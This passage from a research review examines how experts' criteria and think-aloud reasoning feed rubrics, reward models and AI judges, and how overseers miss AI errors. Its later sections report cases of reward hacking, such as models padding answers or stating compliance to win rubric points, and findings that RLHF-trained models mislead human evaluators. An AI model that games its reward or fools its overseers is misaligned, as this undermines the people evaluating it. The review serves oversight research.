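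The sessions also revealed things that a final list of criteria would have hidden. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. Two others had the same written criterion, that the output should contain no hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore #Nike entirely and the other wanted it to drop only the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check for the symbol, which was right only for the second.

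Criteria drift is a good reason to collect criteria while experts judge actual outputs. Someone who writes a rubric in advance has to predict how the model will fail and decide how much failure is acceptable before seeing any examples. More planning time may not solve this, since Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle as long as new outputs keep arriving. They note that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they discover common mistakes.

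But revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or they may have got used to a mediocre model.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) examined how seeing AI answers influences the criteria people write for judging them. They interviewed five dietitians and five maths teachers. The experts first read a request to a model, such as one about managing Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then saw three AI answers and revised or added to their criteria. Ten people who had been clients of dietitians or had received tutoring did the same, as did five language models.

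The groups cared about different things. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian set numerical limits for sugar, fibre and protein, while a lay participant wanted a list of every ingredient. The models' criteria mostly restated the request, and some contradicted the experts'. When a student needed a hint for solving an equation, one model's criterion required the answer to break down the next steps, but a teacher wanted it to stop after the first step. If the model had written the rubric alone, the answer the teacher preferred would have lost points. These models date from 2024 and had very simple prompts, so newer ones might write better criteria.

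The experts put more of their knowledge into the criteria after they saw the answers. For example, after seeing an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion to exclude both. But all three groups also wrote criteria that described what the answers already did well, such as using bulleted lists. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote an average of 4.2. They may have noticed something they had taken for granted, or they may have copied what the models did.

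Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data instead of something more general. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if the budget allows, review outputs afterwards.

This is compatible with the lesson from EvalGen if the developer keeps both sets of criteria. Experts could write down what they expect from a good answer, then think aloud over answers from several models, while the analyst notes which criteria came up only during the think-aloud. A new criterion that rules out a harmful diet probably deserves more trust than one that rewards the format of the answers shown.

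Neither study tested whether the earlier or later criteria lead to better scores, but Shankar and colleagues compared checks based on human-chosen criteria with checks from a fully automatic tool. On 100 product descriptions, the four checks based on human-chosen criteria caught 73% of the bad outputs, while the automatic tool's nine checks caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. On 84 outputs from a medical task, the two methods did equally well. The researchers chose the criteria and also graded the outputs, which may have favoured their own checks.

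### One team's shortcuts

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) shows how such work can go when time is short. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks on a small team building a chatbot to advise university teachers. The study is detailed but covers only that team.

The developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice but found the criteria too generic. They then held three workshops, each with two teaching experts, who edited the draft and compared the chatbot's answers with scores from an AI judge. The experts disagreed with some of the scores but made only minor edits, because they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see the effect on the scores. They also repeatedly started judging the chatbot instead of the criteria.

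Judging the chatbot came more naturally to the experts than defining criteria. In a think-aloud session, they could have just judged its responses and left the criteria to an analyst. Szymanski and colleagues suggest think-aloud protocols as one way to capture experts' reasoning, but they didn't try them.

Later, the team asked experts to score whole conversations using the criteria. This was so tedious that the developers took over, confident that they had learned in the workshops how experts would apply the criteria. That saved time, but the scores then relied on the developers' idea of expert judgement.

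The developers also paid less attention to criteria on which most scores were perfect, because these didn't help distinguish their chatbot from another model. This makes sense when choosing between two models, but dropping such criteria to shorten a rubric is risky. If two medical models both avoid fatal doses, a developer might drop the item about them and then fail to notice when the next model recommends one.

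### Standards from several hundred hours of interviews

Forum AI, a company that builds evaluations from expert judgement, has put much more effort into the process. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's method, which draws on several hundred hours of interviews. Forum AI has an interest in showing that expert input is worth the cost.

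Senior experts evaluate the same AI outputs and explain their reasoning in detail. Interviewers ask which cues the experts noticed, what comparisons they made and how their judgement would change if the output were different. The method adapts cognitive task analysis, so it produces explanations rather than think-aloud protocols. A small group within the company turns the transcripts into written standards, which other experts use to label outputs. Engineers then adjust an AI judge to reproduce these labels as closely as possible.

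The company first applied the method to AI answers about the news. To judge neutrality, the experts settled on a flowchart that starts with the type of request. An answer that argues for one side is acceptable if the user asked for one, but not if the user asked an open question. The same approach would help with the pharmacist's restart item, since the judge could first check whether the patient should ever take the drug again.

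Pairs of experts independently labelled the same material to test the standards. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.83 for the type of source an answer cited, 0.69 for whether the source was state-controlled, and 0.72 for whether an answer was neutral. For the political lean of answers that weren't neutral, it was 0.65, just below the company's minimum of 0.67.

The automated judge came close to the experts' agreed labels, with F1 scores of 0.81 for source type, 0.97 for state control and 0.86 for neutrality. F1 combines precision (how many of the cases the judge puts in a category belong there) with recall (how many of the cases that belong there it finds), and a perfect score is 1. However, classifying a source as a newspaper or a think tank is much easier than judging the quality of an answer.

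Goldfarb and colleagues also compared their judge of source quality with rubrics that two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, wrote without expert guidance.

| Agreement with experts | Judge with expert guidance | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking individual sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Detecting bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking whole answers by their sources (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

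They conclude that encoding expert reasoning is the critical step. The comparison can't establish this, because the expert-guided judge used the standards from the interviews and was also tuned repeatedly against about 230 labelled sources. The coding agents had a minimal description of the task, examples without labels, and one chance to revise their work. A judge tuned on the labels without the interviews might have done nearly as well.

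The agents also could not know exactly which sources the experts counted as bad. The written definitions alone might have closed much of the gap. Goldfarb and colleagues leave it to future work to isolate how much expert input contributes. Even with its advantages, their judge agreed only modestly with the experts about whole answers, which are usually what a developer wants to score.

### When experts disagree with one another

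A rubric meant to represent experts in general requires some agreement among them about what is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied choices between proposals for AI safety research, on which experts often disagree. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 model-written proposals, with four researchers scoring each one. They also wrote comments and rated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

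Before these discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers from another pair 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards, the figure was 49%, so discussion didn't bring the researchers closer together overall. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion may therefore have made researchers' confidence a better guide to whether others would agree, but both of these figures come from fewer than 80 comparisons.

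For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The closer calls they left out are probably common in real work, and a rubric would be least reliable on them.

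Some of the disagreement may be due to haste. A reader discussing *TASTE* on the web forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the schedule of 90 minutes for individual scoring and 60 for discussion for every 15 proposals. With more time, they might have agreed more or found better reasons to disagree. If the differences are real, a rubric based on one researcher's remarks could capture that person's standards perfectly and still predict a colleague's choices badly.

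Baig and colleagues also tested whether models judged better with a rubric or with examples of researchers' preferences. Most models did better with the rubric than with no guidance. Adding examples helped some models further but made others worse. Models that had seen examples often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. This is a reason to want criteria as well as labels, although the rubric here was the scoring guide the researchers had been given and wasn't drawn from what they said.

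However, models don't always follow a rubric. This rubric included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A developer should check whether the AI judge is using the experts' criteria before blaming those criteria for poor scores.

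### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares a rubric based on think-aloud transcripts with one that experts wrote themselves. A developer could do this with 30 pharmacists and a set of AI answers. Half of the pharmacists would think aloud while judging the answers, and analysts would turn the transcripts into rubrics. The other half would judge the same answers in silence and then write down their criteria. A model would also be given the answers and write its own rubrics. Both groups and the model need the same answers, because otherwise any advantage of thinking aloud might come from seeing examples, as it might have in InteractEval.

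The same judge would then apply all the rubrics to new pairs of answers, preferably from a different AI model. The developer would compare the results with the silent choices of other pharmacists who had not contributed to any rubric. Some pairs should contain planted errors, because the new pharmacists can also be fooled. (Whether a checklist helps people notice such errors themselves is a separate question.)

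Suppose a think-aloud rubric and a written one lead to different choices on 60 of 300 new pairs. The think-aloud rubric matches the new pharmacists' choices on 38 of these, and the written one on 22. The think-aloud rubric's advantage is about 5 percentage points over all 300 pairs, which is barely significant by a standard test (16/√60 ≈ 2.1, where the usual threshold is 1.96).

Even then, the developer would know only that one rubric was better than another. A different analyst might have made a worse rubric from the same transcripts, just as usability analysts find different problems in the same recordings. It would be better to divide each half of the pharmacists into five groups of three, make a separate rubric from each group, and have the model write five too. If the think-aloud rubrics were usually better, the developer could attribute the difference to the method.

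The advantage might still be too small to justify the cost. If two pharmacists choose the same answer 77% of the time and a model's own rubric matches them 75% of the time, transcripts can't improve agreement much, though they might still help catch rare, dangerous errors. The developer should also tune an AI judge on the choices of the pharmacists who thought aloud, once with their transcripts and once without. That would show whether the transcripts add anything to the choices, which Forum AI's comparison could not show.

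## Turning what experts say into reward models

A developer can read a rubric and correct it, but can't do the same with most reward models, because they are neural networks that learn from thousands of human choices and output only a number. Nobody appears to have published a reward model trained on recordings of experts thinking aloud. The closest evidence concerns reasons that people typed or language models generated, and it is mixed.

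### How a reward model learns from clicks

Most reward models that learn from choices use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.13 if that probability was 88% and 2.13 if it was 12%.

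Only the difference between two reward model scores matters. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that their best model's scores on a standard test ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and that a score makes sense only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same question.

The formula also leaves out the reasons for a preference. If one pharmacist prefers A because she thinks B exaggerates a risk, and another because she thinks B understates it, their labels are identical.

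Labels can also leave it unclear which feature people were responding to. Suppose a reward is a × accuracy + b × length, and in every training pair the chosen answer was one unit more accurate and one unit longer. The difference in scores is a + b, so a model with a = 2 and b = 0 fits the choices exactly as well as one with a = 0 and b = 2. If the more accurate answer in a new pair is one unit shorter, it has an 88% chance of being preferred under the first model and a 12% chance under the second. More labels of the same kind wouldn't show which model is right, but a remark about accuracy, such as "no, you don't monitor that, you stop it", might.

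Real data are less extreme, though they do lean towards longer or shorter answers. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in one popular dataset, the preferred answers averaged 1,305 characters and the rejected ones 1,124. In another, the preferred answers were shorter, averaging 784 characters against 978.

### Four ways to use the reasons

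A developer could use transcripts to decide which labels to trust. If a pharmacist says she chose an answer because it had a table, the developer could delete that label or give it a fifth of the weight of the others. This assumes that the reason she gave decided her choice. If she only mentioned the table in passing, the developer would be deleting or down-weighting a good label. A bad label would keep its full weight if she invented a sound reason for it.

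Weighting labels by strength of preference can make a reward model more accurate. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators said whether an answer was slightly better, better or much better than another. Multiplying the training penalty by 1, 2 or 3 to match raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 91.5% to 92.7%. The team also discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, which removes individual slips but keeps any bias the annotators share.

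Another option is to train the model to score each criterion separately and then add up the scores. The pharmacist doesn't need to know what decided her choice, as long as she is right that an answer lacks a restart date. But the developer has to get the weights for each criterion from another source, because how often experts mention a criterion is a poor guide to its influence. Criteria she didn't mention are also hard to score, since her silence about readability could mean that the answer was readable or that she never thought about it. Separate scores may not improve accuracy either. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a model trained on ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity scored 92.4%, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0%.

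The developer could instead train a model to write out its reasons before it gives a verdict, using the experts' reasons as examples. This method depends the most on how accurately the reports reflect the experts' thinking. If the experts composed their reasons after choosing, the model will learn to write justifications instead of the reasoning that led to the choices.

Finally, the developer could turn the reasons into a rubric and reward each item that an answer satisfies. This method depends least on experts accurately reporting what influenced them, because an item can be useful even if it didn't affect the judgment of the expert who mentioned it. Omissions still matter because an answer gets no reward for a strength that no expert mentioned.

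### Whether reasons improve the model

Just and colleagues made an early attempt using reasons generated by a language model. They told the language model which of two answers was preferred, had it explain why, and then trained a model to predict both the choice and the explanation. They trained this model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Reaching a win rate of about 60% against the starting model took 3,000 pairs with explanations and 9,000 without. On one dataset, the average answer also shrank from 2,021 characters to 364.

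The explanations had to be relevant. When the researchers shuffled them so that each was attached to the wrong pair, the resulting model won fewer than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the proper explanations. Reversing their meaning was nearly as harmful. But a language model had written even the proper explanations to fit a known answer, so they didn't record anyone's thinking. A developer who finds that experts' reasons improve a reward model therefore can't conclude that the reasons are true, because merely plausible ones may improve it just as much.

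Training models on reasons written by people did not help at first. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model that learned to write an annotator's justification before its verdict scored 88.1% on RewardBench. The same kind of model scored 90.0% when it learned only to name the better answer, and the best model trained with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula scored 94.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that models learn why an answer is better more effectively on their own than by copying human explanations. They warn that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that annotators wrote their reasons in free form, so more structured reasons might give a different result.

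In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split people's written reasons into short lists of specific points and had models list their own reasons before choosing between two responses. One task asked for adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The annotators preferred the second set, partly because the first ran over the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose the second set, but the reasons it listed included the emoji and the heading that described the adverts as under 100 characters. It matched none of the annotators' four points, whereas the larger o3 matched three.

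The researchers then trained a model with a reward that multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is higher when the model lists more of the annotators' reasons and lists them earlier. If the annotators gave four reasons and the model's list matches two of them, in first and third place, the reason score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matches are in fourth and fifth place, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. This model beat one trained on verdicts alone by 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench, two other tests of reward models.

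So reasons seem to help more when a model gets credit for matching their substance than when it copies their wording, although the two experiments also used different data and models. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which is too strong. A model whose list of reasons differs from the annotators' may have found a flaw they missed, and even when the lists match, the model may have reached its verdict some other way.

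The most direct test of turning reasons into rewarded items uses feedback from *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which collected comments from more than 7,000 people. The annotators wrote two to ten sentences about each AI answer. They had to begin with a verdict, such as "The response is mostly helpful", and then give their reasons, which makes this feedback very different from thinking aloud.

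Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, had a language model turn this feedback into yes-or-no principles, such as whether a piece of code includes comments, and quote the words that supported each one. They then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle, and compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same questions and answers.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Trained on principles | Bradley-Terry |
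|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 85.5% | 89.2% |
| Hard pairs | 80.5% | 64.2% |
| Overall | 83.6% | 78.5% |

Each hard pair contained a polished but worse answer and a plainer but better one, so the principles helped most where style was misleading. The comparison slightly favors the first model, because the researchers told it which principle suited each category of question. It still scored 81.9% when they gave it "accuracy of information" as the principle for every question.

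The method also discarded most of what people had written. It kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had expressed something similar, which cut about 1.2 million principles to 100,000. More than half of the distinct principles that remained were single words, such as "clarity". The method would almost certainly have dropped the pharmacist's idea of changing the antibiotic, and it might have kept "you don't monitor that, you stop it" only as "accuracy".

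### Inferring the criteria from choices alone

A developer might not need think-aloud protocols, because experts' choices also contain information about their criteria. Choices are cheap to collect, and people can make them in silence and without introspecting. Xie, Huang and colleagues make the best case for relying on them in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (2025).

Auto-Rubric shows a language model a pair of answers and the human choice between them, and asks for criteria that explain the choice. A judge model then applies the criteria without seeing the choice. If it picks the wrong answer, the first model revises the criteria, up to ten times. Auto-Rubric then merges the results from many pairs, keeps the criteria that differ most from one another, and sorts them under five headings. Seventy pairs were enough. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor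 to RewardBench.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with no rubric | 74.37% |
| Qwen3-8B with a general prompt written by people | 78.93% |
| Qwen3-8B with the rubric from 70 pairs | 80.91% |
| A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs | 78.20% |

Seventy choices beat 26 million, which is remarkable, but the judge already scored 74% without the 70, and the prompt written by people made up most of the difference. Rubrics from human choices and rubrics from GPT-4's choices worked about equally well, averaging 84.6% and 84.4% over four tests. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. It could also mean that the 70 pairs mainly brought out standards the judge had already learned, in which case the method would work less well where the judge lacks specialist knowledge. The researchers themselves say that rubrics from general conversations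 may miss the finer points of specialised fields.

Criteria that a model writes for itself can also make its judgments less accurate. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had two small reward models write a rubric for each question before judging. Average accuracy over four tests fell from 55.0% to 52.8% for the weaker model and rose from 74.7% to 75.6% for the stronger one. On a set of difficult pairs, good rubrics raised the stronger model's accuracy from 61% to 75%, and bad ones lowered it to 49%. Some of that gap comes from how GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics, which was partly by how well they separated the preferred answer from the other.

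Their remedy also needs only choices, which here came from GPT-4's scores rather than from people. They generated 16 rubrics for each pair and measured whether each one moved the judge towards the preferred answer or away from it. They then trained one model to write helpful rubrics and another to ignore misleading ones. Average accuracy rose to 58.3% for the weaker model and 78.5% for the stronger one, which matches what the stronger model achieved with rubrics from a model four times its size.

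Researchers can also look for criteria inside a trained reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) splits a model's internal activity into many features and has GPT-4o describe the texts that activate each one. One feature associated with human preference activates on structured, analytical content, such as calculations. People may prefer such answers because the analysis is good or because it looks good.

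### Separating standards from biases

The same ambiguity affects every method that works from choices alone. Auto-Rubric keeps criteria that lead a judge to the answer people chose. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which applies the idea to images, uses the same check and calls it a weak safeguard. Kawabata and Sugawara count a rubric as helpful if it moves the judge towards the answer labelled as better. If the labels come from pharmacists who tend to choose long answers, "covers the topic comprehensively" will pass all these checks, even if the pharmacists were responding only to length. A method that predicts their choices more accurately will also reproduce that bias more closely.

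A written rubric at least lets developers see and delete some biases, and some evidence suggests that this helps. Xie and colleagues trained a language model on choices made by their rubric-guided judge, and its win rate on one test rose from 54.2% to 57.0% after a correction for style, including length. With the same correction, the win rate of a model trained with a conventional reward model fell from 55.1% to 50.3%. However, developers would probably not think to delete a criterion such as "comprehensive", even though it can favor longer answers.

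Think-aloud transcripts could help here because experts mostly state reasons they are willing to defend. A developer could infer one list of criteria from choices experts made silently, code another from the transcripts, and compare the two. A criterion on both lists is probably a real standard. If the choices suggest that length matters but no pharmacist mentions it, as in the earlier example of fitted and stated weights, the developer has reason to suspect a bias. The omission doesn't prove bias, since experts also leave out what they do automatically. The developer should therefore ask other pharmacists whether an answer should get credit for being longer if it says nothing more, a question they can answer without knowing anything about their own past choices.

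Some influences on a judgment won't show up in what people say. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* preferred the second answer they saw in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Better models may have written more of the second answers, or the annotators may have favoured whichever answer they read last. As with the stockings, showing the answers in the opposite order would settle the question, whereas asking people wouldn't.

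Recording experts may also be practical on a small scale. If each comparison took five minutes, recording the 6,766 training pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference* would take about 560 hours, but 70 pairs would take less than six. A developer could run Auto-Rubric on the same 70 choices with and without the transcripts, then test which rubric better predicts other experts' choices when the longer answer is worse.

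### Rewarding the words

However the criteria are turned into a reward, training a language model on that reward makes anything that raises the score more common. The pharmacist who wanted a warning about muscle damage was thinking of a patient who needed one, but a language model can earn the same points by adding the warning to every answer about any drug. If the judge is as easy to mislead as o3-mini was, the model could earn points for "under 100 characters" by writing those words above an advert of any length.

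In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical questions with rubrics as rewards, keeping the rubrics the same but changing the AI judge that applied them. Before training, 4% of the model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, 97% did with one judge and 16% with another. Since the rubrics were identical, much of the difference must have come from how the judges applied them. Some of the extra text was useful, because every judge produced a model that did better than the untrained one when answers could run to full length. But with GPT-4o mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the share of answers at the limit from 43% to 0.2% without lowering the score, which suggests that much of the text was padding.

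A length penalty works only because the developer knows to look for length. Stated criteria will have other, unforeseen loopholes, partly because experts form their criteria on answers from models that hadn't yet been trained to satisfy them. A developer can check for this by having new pharmacists compare answers from before and after training, without thinking aloud or seeing the rubric. If the reward has risen sharply but they choose the newer answers only half the time, the model has probably learned to satisfy the wording of the criteria without giving better answers. The developer could then record pharmacists thinking aloud about the highest-scoring answers they rejected, to find out what the wording left out.

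## Where overseers are fooled, and what their talk shows of it

When pharmacists reject an answer that a reward model scored highly, the developer at least learns that something is wrong. If the answer fools the pharmacists too, their choices won't reveal the problem.

An overseer is fooled when she accepts a wrong output and is confident that it is right. Someone who accepts a wrong output despite doubts has also made a mistake, but she may ask a colleague or look the matter up, and her doubts might come out in a recording. A fooled overseer has no such doubts to make her hesitate.

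Experience only partly protects experts from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Sánchez points out that AI tools in clinical use make far fewer errors than this and that no patient's care depended on the ratings, so the drop may be smaller in practice.

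In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people can make more mistakes in judging a model's answers after the model has been trained on human approval.

### Three ways to miss an error

In the 1970s the radiologist Harold Kundel and the psychologist Calvin Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, and divided the missed nodules into three kinds. Sometimes the radiologist never looked at the nodule. Sometimes he looked at it too briefly to recognise it. Sometimes he looked at it for a long time but didn't report it, which suggests that he noticed something suspicious and decided it was harmless.

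A pharmacist can fail to correct an error in an AI answer in three ways. Suppose an answer recommends 500 mg of clarithromycin twice a day for a patient with severe kidney failure, who should normally get half that. She may skip the line with the dose, read it without thinking of the patient's kidneys, or think the dose is high but decide that it won't matter for a short course. A clearer layout might help if she skipped the line, and a reminder to check kidney function might help if she didn't make the connection. Neither would help much if she had considered the problem and dismissed it.

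A transcript, a gaze recording and an action log each give different clues about what happened:

| What happened | Transcript | Gaze recording | Action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never looked at the dose | Nothing about the dose | Her eyes never reach the line | She may not have scrolled down far enough |
| She looked but didn't recognise the error | Nothing, or "five hundred twice a day, okay" | Her eyes reach the line, perhaps briefly | Probably no search for the correct dose |
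| She recognised the error but dismissed it | Perhaps "bit high, but it's a short course" | Her eyes may stay on the line or return to it | Perhaps a search, followed by approval |

The transcript is the best of the three for finding errors that she dismissed, because it may include her reason. But if she says nothing about the dose, any row of the table could apply. She may even have noticed the error and counted it against the answer, but not mentioned it because she was busy reading or thought it too obvious. An analyst therefore also needs her verdict. A spoken mistake such as "five hundred twice a day, okay" is much more informative than silence, since it shows that she read the dose and accepted it.

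Gaze recordings are less useful for text than for X-rays. A long look at a sentence may mean that the reader is suspicious, or only that the sentence is badly written. Gaze can also show whether someone looked at a nodule, but many AI answers go wrong by leaving something out, such as a warning, and an omission gives the reader nothing to look at. The remark "Restart when, though? Doesn't say" shows that the pharmacist noticed an omission, which would be hard to tell from her eye movements.

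A study that Sánchez describes suggests that experts can take the absence of an AI prompt as reassurance. Ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures don't estimate how often readers miss cancers in ordinary screening.

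### Scientists reading answers about their own papers

The most direct think-aloud evidence on which AI errors experts miss comes from *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*. Its participants were ten scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. A system built on the open model Mixtral-8x7B answered the questions.

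In the first part of a two-hour session, the scientists read the answers for the first time and talked about their reactions. In the second, they went through a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors. The researchers had based the checklist on errors in 68 earlier answers, which other scientists had judged. The table gives the number of scientists who noticed some of these errors in each part.

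| Error | While thinking aloud | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstanding the question | 8 | 1 |
| Inventing page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Inventing citation details, such as authors or dates | 1 | 8 |

The right-hand column seems to count only new discoveries, which would explain why nobody noticed a misinterpretation with the checklist.

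Without help, the scientists were good at noticing when an answer failed to make sense of their work. One asked how diffractive optics are made and received an accurate description of their properties and uses. "Most everything here is true, but none of it is how they're made," the scientist said. A reader who knew less about optics could easily have accepted the answer.

The scientists were much worse at noticing invented citation details. Only one did so unprompted, by spotting mistakes in their own name. The study presents this as a lucky discovery, which doesn't fit its mention elsewhere of an expert who checked citations deliberately. Many more scientists found such errors with the checklist, though the text names only five and the table has eight.

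The scientists probably had the knowledge to catch these errors, since many found them once they were asked a question that pointed to the right place. They may have skipped the references, or read them without wondering whether they were real. The transcripts don't show which, though eye tracking might have. The researchers suspect that the scientists didn't know language models often invent citations, and that checking them was too much work in a limited session.

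Every scientist used the checklist on a second reading, and the study had no group that reread the answers without it, so some of the new discoveries might have come from rereading alone. But the second reading did little to help scientists notice other inventions, which most had missed the first time. One scientist noticed invented terminology on the first reading and one noticed invented numbers, and no one else noticed either with the checklist. This suggests that the question about citations made the difference, unless invented citations were just much more common than the other inventions.

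The results may not apply to current AI systems, because Mixtral-8x7B dates from 2023 and was a fairly small model even then. Newer systems probably invent fewer citations, but people may also check less carefully for an error they rarely see. All ten scientists came from one institution, where three of the researchers also worked. The scientists were judging answers about their own papers, so an expert reading about someone else's work would probably miss more errors.

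The checklist also lacked separate questions for three kinds of error that some scientists noticed while thinking aloud: invented equations, invented technical properties and false claims about general science. A developer who replaced free reading with a checklist might miss such errors. Adding questions isn't an easy solution, since the scientists already found 34 questions tiring.

### Analysts who checked and were reassured

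The scientists mostly missed invented citations because they didn't check them. People who do check can still be fooled, and a recording may show how. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, observed 22 analysts at a large software company checking the work of OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an AI tool that writes and runs code to answer questions about data.

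The analysts had to imagine that an intern had used the tool and wanted to know whether its answer was right. They could inspect its explanation, its code and the data at each stage. The tool had made a real error in eight of the ten tasks. The researchers encouraged the analysts to think aloud and to say why they were using each part of the screen, so some of what they said was explanation. They had also done a practice task that contained an error, which gave them reason to be careful.

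In one task, a user asked an AI how many items customers had bought in November and later returned. The user wanted the number of different products, but the AI counted individual units. One analyst went through the original data by hand, but relied on the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The AI's result matched this expectation, so the analyst declared it correct. An action log would have recorded the analyst's careful work with the data, but not that the expected answer came from the work being checked.

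In another task, the AI had to find the city with the most incoming flights, but it filtered the data in the wrong order and counted bookings instead of flights. An analyst was sceptical at first because the table of results contained too little information. After comparing the AI's explanation and code with the data, the analyst decided the result "looked more or less correct". The analyst was like the radiologist who notices something suspicious and dismisses it, except that the analyst's doubt was not about the actual error.

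Other analysts noticed problems by using knowledge that didn't come from the AI. One saw *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. Another thought 2,800 flights sounded like a lot for one day and investigated. These examples suggest that it is useful, when coding a think-aloud transcript, to distinguish checks that rely on independent evidence from those that rely on the AI's own account. A pharmacist can check a dose by looking it up in a reference book. If she only rereads the AI's explanation, she will probably become more confident whether or not the dose is right.

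Analysts often noticed errors sooner when the AI stated its assumptions. For example, the AI stated its incorrect assumption that a column labelled "2021" contained each hotel's rank that year. The researchers didn't deliberately vary whether the AI stated its assumptions, so those errors may just have been easier to find. But it would be worth testing whether stated assumptions make AI answers less likely to fool people.

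Gu and colleagues list the main steps in all 52 of the analysts' checks, 39 of which involved an error by the AI. For 11 of those 39, they list no step at which the analyst noticed a problem. They don't report how often analysts reached the wrong conclusion, and the 11 checks don't give that number. One of them ended without a verdict, and analysts in the other 28 may have noticed something other than the real error.

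### Programmers who checked the wrong thing

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) traced more precisely where people's checks fail. They had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks supplied with the task. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code.

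Dissanayake and colleagues do not report asking participants to think aloud. They relied on action logs, video, eye tracking, ratings and a short final interview, so the study shows how much a researcher can learn without recording people's thoughts as they work.

In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a member's charges and subtracted refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

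The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them. The other 43 failed at different points:

| How far the participant got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
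| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Most of the failures therefore happened because participants never ran a test that could have revealed the defect. Few of them had accepted the code without further checks. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79% of the failed attempts. By the definition used here, the agent had fooled them in most of these cases.

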